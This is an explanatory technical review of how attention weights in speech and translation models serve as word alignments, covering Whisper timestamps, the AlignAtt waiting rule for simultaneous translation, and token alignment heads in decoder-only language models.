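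Attention weights are also much faster to obtain than saliency maps. For the largest model, producing the transcripts or translations along with their attention weights took 3 to 6.5 minutes on one graphics processor, while the saliency maps took six to eight days. Papi and colleagues recommend using attention as a supplementary clue, not a substitute for measuring influence.

### Why averaging helps here

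Averaging the heads clearly improved the match with the audio maps. In the smallest model, the correlation was 0.521 for the best single head and 0.588 for the averaged heads of layer 6. Averaging the layers as well made little difference, changing the correlation by between −0.011 and +0.026 from that of the best single layer across all models and tasks.

This is consistent with the finding that averaging layers ruins word alignments, because the two tests measure different things. An alignment uses only the largest weight in each row, so a small shift can turn a correct link into a wrong one. A correlation compares all the weights. Suppose four stretches of audio have relevances of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0, and their attention weights are 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0. The largest weight is on the wrong stretch, but the correlation is 0.94. If several heads or layers each find part of the relevant audio,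 their average can match the relevances across all the audio better than any one of them.

Papi and colleagues also read only the step that predicts each word. They did not test alignment with input, which averaging harmed most in the text models. They also rescaled the attention on each stretch of audio before comparing it with the maps, to discount stretches that attract attention regardless of the word. Plain averages of a text model's attention are not corrected in this way for the end token.

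## Reading alignments from speech models and decoder-only language models

Speech recognisers use attention weights to work out when each word was spoken, and live translation systems use them to decide when to wait for more audio. Both usually take the weights from a single layer or a few selected heads. Language models such as Gemma also need selected heads, because only a small share of their heads align words. Papers on these systems discuss the choice of decoding step less than the choice of layer or heads, and some leave it unclear.

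### Word timestamps in Whisper

Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, is an encoder-decoder Transformer whose source is audio instead of text. *CrisperWhisper* (2024), which adapts Whisper for verbatim transcripts, explains how to get timestamps from Whisper's attention. The encoder produces one vector, or frame, for every 20 milliseconds of audio, and the decoder's cross-attention spreads its weights over these frames. If the weights for *student* concentrate on frames 40 to 60, the speaker said the word about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds into the recording.

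Each version of Whisper has a list of the cross-attention heads that follow the timing of words most closely. The multilingual "base" version has six decoder layers with eight heads each, and its list contains eight of these 48: one in layer 4, three in layer 5 and four in layer 6. The smaller "tiny" version has four layers, and five of its six listed heads are in the top layer.

*CrisperWhisper* treats the weights as showing which audio matters for "the current token's prediction", so they align audio with the output token. The listed heads in Whisper's base version are in the same layers as most next-word heads in six-layer translation models. Whisper's shallow layers may still have current-word heads, because if the listed heads were chosen at the step that predicts each word, the search would have missed any head that aligns the input word.

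To time an existing transcript, the program runs Whisper with forced decoding and collects the weights of the selected heads. It smooths them with a median filter, averages the heads, and then uses dynamic time warping to find the best path through the resulting table of tokens and frames. The path starts at the first token and first frame and ends at the last of each. If $c_{i,j}$ is the cost of matching token $i$ with frame $j$, which is low where the attention is high, the cheapest path to that cell costs

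$$D_{i,j} = c_{i,j} + \min\left(D_{i-1,j-1},\; D_{i-1,j},\; D_{i,j-1}\right)$$

The path can only move forward, which rules out many errors. Suppose *the* occurs twice in a sentence and the weights for the first *the* peak on the audio of the second. Linking each word to the audio where its weight is largest would place the first *the* after words that follow it. Dynamic time warping could do this only by also moving the words in between, which would then match their own weights poorly. The constraint suits transcription, where words and audio come in the same order, but not translation, where the order often changes.

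OpenAI labelled the feature experimental in the code change that introduced it, *word-level timestamps in `transcribe()`*, and the timestamps are indeed imprecise. *Where Words Begin and End* (2026) tested them on TIMIT, a collection of recorded English sentences with word boundaries marked by hand:

| Method | Average error | Boundaries within 20 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper's cross-attention with dynamic time warping | 41.2 ms | 41.5% |
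| MFA, a statistical aligner for speech | 19.1 ms | 68.2% |
| Whisper trained on human word boundaries | 10.5 ms | 89.0% |

The cross-attention result comes from a favourable setup, which uses the three heads, out of 640, that best matched human boundaries on other recordings and corrects for a constant delay. A published benchmark that used a common Whisper timestamp tool reports an average error of 96.8 ms.

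*Whisper Has an Internal Word Aligner* (2025) improves timestamps without training by feeding in the transcript one character at a time instead of in word pieces, and by keeping only the heads whose weights look like an alignment. Its timestamps were more accurate than those of earlier methods at tolerances between 20 and 100 ms. Earlier work typically allowed errors of more than 200 ms, which can be longer than a short word such as *a*, so a timestamp could fall on the wrong word and still count as correct.

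### How AlignAtt decides when to wait

Simultaneous translation systems translate while the speaker is still talking. If they translate too early, the model has to guess from incomplete speech, but waiting delays the translation. *AlignAtt* (Papi, Turchi and Negri, 2023) uses cross-attention to decide when to translate. It works with a speech translation model trained on complete recordings, without retraining.

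Each time more audio arrives, the model drafts a continuation of the translation. The system links each drafted word to the frame with the largest weight, then outputs the words from left to right until one links to audio that is too recent to trust. If $n$ frames have arrived and the last $f$ count as too recent, the system outputs word $i$ only if

$$\operatorname*{argmax}_j W_{i,j} \le n - f$$

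In one example with $f = 2$, the system outputs *Ich werde heute* and stops because the next drafted word, *darüber* ("about it"), links to one of the last two frames. Once more audio has arrived, the model drafts *über Klima sprechen* ("talk about climate") instead, and the system outputs all three words. If it had output *darüber*, it would have had to continue a different sentence. A larger $f$ makes such mistakes less likely but increases the delay.

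AlignAtt uses attention weights from layer 4 of a six-layer decoder, averaged over its eight heads. Papi and colleagues chose this layer to match EDAtt, the earlier method they wanted to compare it with. In six-layer text models, layer 4 aligned the output word clearly worse than layer 5. AlignAtt can tolerate some of that error because its decision depends only on whether a word's source lies near the end of the audio, so a link that is off by one word often leads to the same decision.

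AlignAtt needs alignment with output because it has to judge a word before accepting it, and the weights for alignment with input come one decoding step later. If a whole draft is available, those later weights may already exist, but they are less relevant. They show which audio corresponds to *darüber*, whereas AlignAtt depends on which audio the model attended to when it chose *darüber*.

Papi and colleagues tested four waiting rules with the same translation model, translating from English into eight languages. Only AlignAtt and EDAtt kept the delay to two seconds or less in every language. EDAtt adds up the attention on the last few frames and waits if the total is too high. AlignAtt translated better than EDAtt at almost every delay, by up to 2 BLEU points. At its best, AlignAtt scored on average within 1 point of a translation made from the complete recording, compared with 1.8 points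 for EDAtt. Both rules use attention from the same layer and heads, so the position of the largest weight appears to be a better guide to when to wait than the total weight on recent audio.

### One self-attention for source and target

Most current language models have only a decoder. The instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far form one sequence, and self-attention covers all of it. The architecture doesn't separate source from target, so a program that reads alignments has to record which positions in the prompt hold the source. If $S$ is the set of those positions, the link for row $i$ of head $h$ is

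$$\operatorname*{argmax}_{j \in S}\; A^{h}_{i,j}$$

The weights in each row still add up to 1, but the weights on the source alone no longer do. In tests of Google's Gemma-4, *AlignAtt4LLM* found that 17% of the attention for an average drafted word fell on the source, 81% on the rest of the prompt, which includes the translation accepted so far, and 2% on the current draft.

For a single head, the low total doesn't matter, since rescaling the source weights leaves the largest one largest. It does matter when several heads are averaged, as in this invented example:

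| | *ein* | *Schüler* |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.02 | **0.08** |
| Head 2 | **0.50** | 0.30 |
| Plain average | **0.26** | 0.19 |
| Average after rescaling each head to 1 | 0.41 | **0.59** |

Head 1 gives *Schüler* clearly more weight than any other source word, but its total weight on the source is so small that head 2 determines the result of the plain average. *AlignAtt4LLM* therefore standardises each head's weights before averaging them to find the link.

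In an encoder-decoder model, heads in every decoder layer, even the shallow ones, attend to the encoder's final output, whereas in a decoder-only model, a head in layer 3 attends to source vectors that have passed through only two layers. Those vectors also contain no information about later source words, because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions.

### Token alignment heads

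In *Token Alignment Heads*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads that map source tokens to target tokens during translation. They found that a small fraction of heads did this in every language model they studied. Papernotes' summary of the paper gives the scoring rule and most of the figures.

The reference links come from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which matched the tokens of each translation with their source tokens. Liu and colleagues kept only the links with a confidence above 0.9. For each head $h$, they then counted how often the largest weight fell on the right source token. If this happened for $g_h$ of the $m$ target tokens with a known source, the head's translation score is

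$$\mathrm{TS}_h = \frac{g_h}{m}$$

A head with a score above 0.1 counts as a token alignment head. Fewer than 8% of heads qualified in models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters, and about 3% did in Mistral-7B. The qualifying heads were concentrated in the middle layers, with almost none in the first or last few.

The threshold is low, since a head can qualify while pointing to the wrong token almost 90% of the time. The study of individual heads in encoder-decoder models required next-word heads to be right more than 70% of the time, so the shares of alignment heads in the two kinds of model are not comparable.

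GPT-4o's links may be another weakness, because small OpenAI models make many errors when asked for alignments directly. But the choice of labelling model may matter little for ranking heads. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) ranked a related type of head in Qwen-2.5-7B twice, using alignments from a different language model each time. For Chinese, the two rankings shared 13 of their top 15 heads and 48 of their top 50.

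The same heads align tokens in different languages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 20 heads for two language pairs usually had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, which means they had at least 18 heads in common. Fine-tuned encoder-decoder models also reused their alignment heads across translation directions.

### Removing the alignment heads

Switching off the token alignment heads lowered BLEU by more than 17 points, while switching off other heads chosen at random had almost no effect. When its top 30 alignment heads were switched off, Llama-3.1-8B copied the English source word for word instead of translating it.

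The model can copy without alignment. When the output so far is identical to the source, it can find the next word by looking up the last word it copied and taking the one after it. This method doesn't work for translation because the output words differ from the source words. The copying therefore fits the idea that these heads connect words across languages.

Random heads are a weak control if they come from all layers, because heads in the middle layers may matter more for any task. But removing the alignment heads barely affected two other tasks, the multilingual reasoning tests XNLI and XCOPA, and often did less damage than removing random heads, which is evidence against this explanation. The evidence for the shallow heads of encoder-decoder models is less direct, because nobody has switched them off selectively.

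Liu and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter model from scratch to see when the heads form:

| Training steps | Share of alignment heads | What else happened |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 8,000 | rose to about 8% | translation improved from 12.6 to 45.8 on chrF++, which compares short character sequences |
| 10,000 to 64,000 | about 5% | the set already included more than 80% of the final alignment heads |
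| 64,000 to 952,000 | fell to 2.6% | weaker alignment heads disappeared |

The heads appear at the same time as the ability to translate, but much else changes that early in training, so the timing alone is weak evidence that one causes the other.

Liu and colleagues also used the alignment heads to select training data. They took the 1.3% of their multilingual data that became hardest to predict with the heads turned off. Removing these texts from the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its chrF++ score from 43.9 to 41.3, and including them three times raised it to 46.7. Scores on other multilingual tasks hardly changed.

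A head's score depends on the decoding step at which its weights are read. A head that always points to the source of the input word would score close to zero if read at the step that predicts the next word. Papernotes refers to the weights of the "current generated token", which suggests the step that predicts the token but could also mean the step that takes it as input. If Liu and colleagues read the weights at the predicting step, the heads they found point to the source of the next word, and the models may also have heads that point to the source of the input word, which the score missed.

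### AlignAtt with a language model

*AlignAtt4LLM* was the first to apply AlignAtt to a decoder-only model. One model transcribes the speech, a second estimates when each word ended, and Gemma-4 translates the transcript. At each update, Gemma-4 drafts up to 16 tokens, and the system accepts them until one links to a source word beyond those available.

To select heads, the system scores all 336 with Liu and colleagues' method, using links from GPT-5-mini, and keeps the best eight for each language pair. Most of these are in the later layers. The average of the eight points to the right source token far more often than the average of all 336:

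| Direction | Best eight heads | All 336 heads |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 90.4% | 68.5% |
| English to Italian | 91.9% | 67.4% |
| English to Chinese | 93.5% | 65.8% |

But better alignments made little difference to the translations. In a separate English-to-German run, a neural quality score was 0.879 with the best eight heads and 0.885 with all 336. Selecting heads mainly reduced the delay, which was 0.1 seconds longer with all the heads, or 0.18 seconds longer when computing time was included.

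Fast serving software computes attention without storing the full table of weights, so reading the weights now takes extra computation. *AlignAtt4LLM* therefore saves the queries and keys of the selected heads and recomputes only the weights it needs. This took 25.4 ms per generated token, including the translation itself, compared with 63.7 ms for a simple implementation that stores every weight.

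The system had two settings, one for a short delay and one for better translations. The competition organisers supplied a baseline for each:

| Direction | Setting | Baseline BLEU | Baseline delay | AlignAtt4LLM BLEU | AlignAtt4LLM delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | fast | 22.4 | 1.81 s | 28.8 | 2.00 s |
| English to German | slow | 26.3 | 2.63 s | 32.6 | 3.53 s |
| English to Italian | fast | 30.6 | 1.76 s | 40.1 | 1.98 s |
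| English to Italian | slow | 37.3 | 3.30 s | 44.5 | 3.48 s |
| English to Chinese | fast | 40.9 | 1.91 s | 36.0 | 1.95 s |
| English to Chinese | slow | 43.9 | 3.48 s | 39.9 | 3.27 s |

For German and Italian, the fast setting beats even the slow baseline, so longer delays alone do not explain the gains. For Chinese, BLEU is 4 to 5 points below the baseline, although a character-based score is equal or slightly higher. The Chinese heads align tokens at least as accurately as the others, so poor alignment is an unlikely cause. *AlignAtt4LLM* attributes the result partly to Gemma-4's weaker Chinese. The baselines are different systems, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of the waiting rule.

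### Causal studies find different heads

Other researchers have searched for translation heads by changing a head's output and measuring the effect on the translation, without first checking where the head attends. The heads they find do not necessarily align words.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, prompted Llama 2 to translate single words, such as *book* from English to Chinese. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on a similar prompt that did not call for a translation. For fewer than 5% of heads, this changed the score of the correct word by more than 1%. These heads were mostly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two of the model's 32 layers. Some attended to the source word, but others attended to the name of a language, a colon or neighbouring tokens. Even those that attended to the source word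 may not be alignment heads, because each prompt contained only one word to translate, so the experiment did not test whether they would attend to the right word among the others in a sentence.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) used whole sentences and separated writing in the right language from preserving the meaning. They gave the model five example translations, then corrupted them by either mixing the target languages or pairing each source with an unrelated sentence. For each part of the task, restoring the output of 5 to 10 heads, fewer than 1% of the total, did most to repair the prediction. The two sets of heads were largely separate.

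This method is unlikely to find alignment heads, because Lasnier and colleagues restored each head's average output over many prompts. That average can carry the general instruction to translate, but not which word of a particular sentence comes next. Consistent with this, adding the average outputs of about 1% of the heads for each part made Gemma-3 translate without an instruction almost as well as with one.

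*The Interlingua Hypothesis* swapped the source sentence for another and measured which heads in Llama-3.1-8B made the correct translation more likely. The most influential heads also helped the model write grammatical sentences within a single language. This seems to conflict with Liu and colleagues' finding that alignment heads mainly serve translation, but the experiment changed the heads only at the last position of the prompt, before the translation began, so it would not detect heads that look up source words later in the translation.

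### Whether late heads align the next word

In encoder-decoder models, shallow heads align the input word and deep heads align the next word. The late heads in Gemma-4 look like they align the next word, but their depth is weak evidence for this. *AlignAtt4LLM* describes AlignAtt in general as finding the source of the next target token, but its formula uses the query at the drafted token's position. Taken literally, the formula uses attention from the step where that token is the input, which would make it alignment with input.

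The heads that Zhang and colleagues studied in Llama 2 are better evidence, because the attention comes from the position that predicts the translated word. The heads that attend to the source at that position are in the middle and final layers, as expected from the next-word pattern. However, the experiment ends at that position, so it doesn't test whether shallower heads would attend to the source one step later.

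In a decoder-only model, the early layers might also lack alignment heads of either kind. A head can match *student* with *Schüler* only if their vectors have something in common, and the early layers may not have processed the source enough for that. Alignment heads would then appear only from the middle layers onward.

Scoring every head at both steps on the same sentences would show whether the next-word explanation holds for decoder-only models. If the pattern carries over, the heads that align the input word should be in earlier layers than those that align the next word, even if both are in the second half of the network. Neither *AlignAtt4LLM* nor Zhang and colleagues made this comparison, so the explanation remains a plausible guess for these models.
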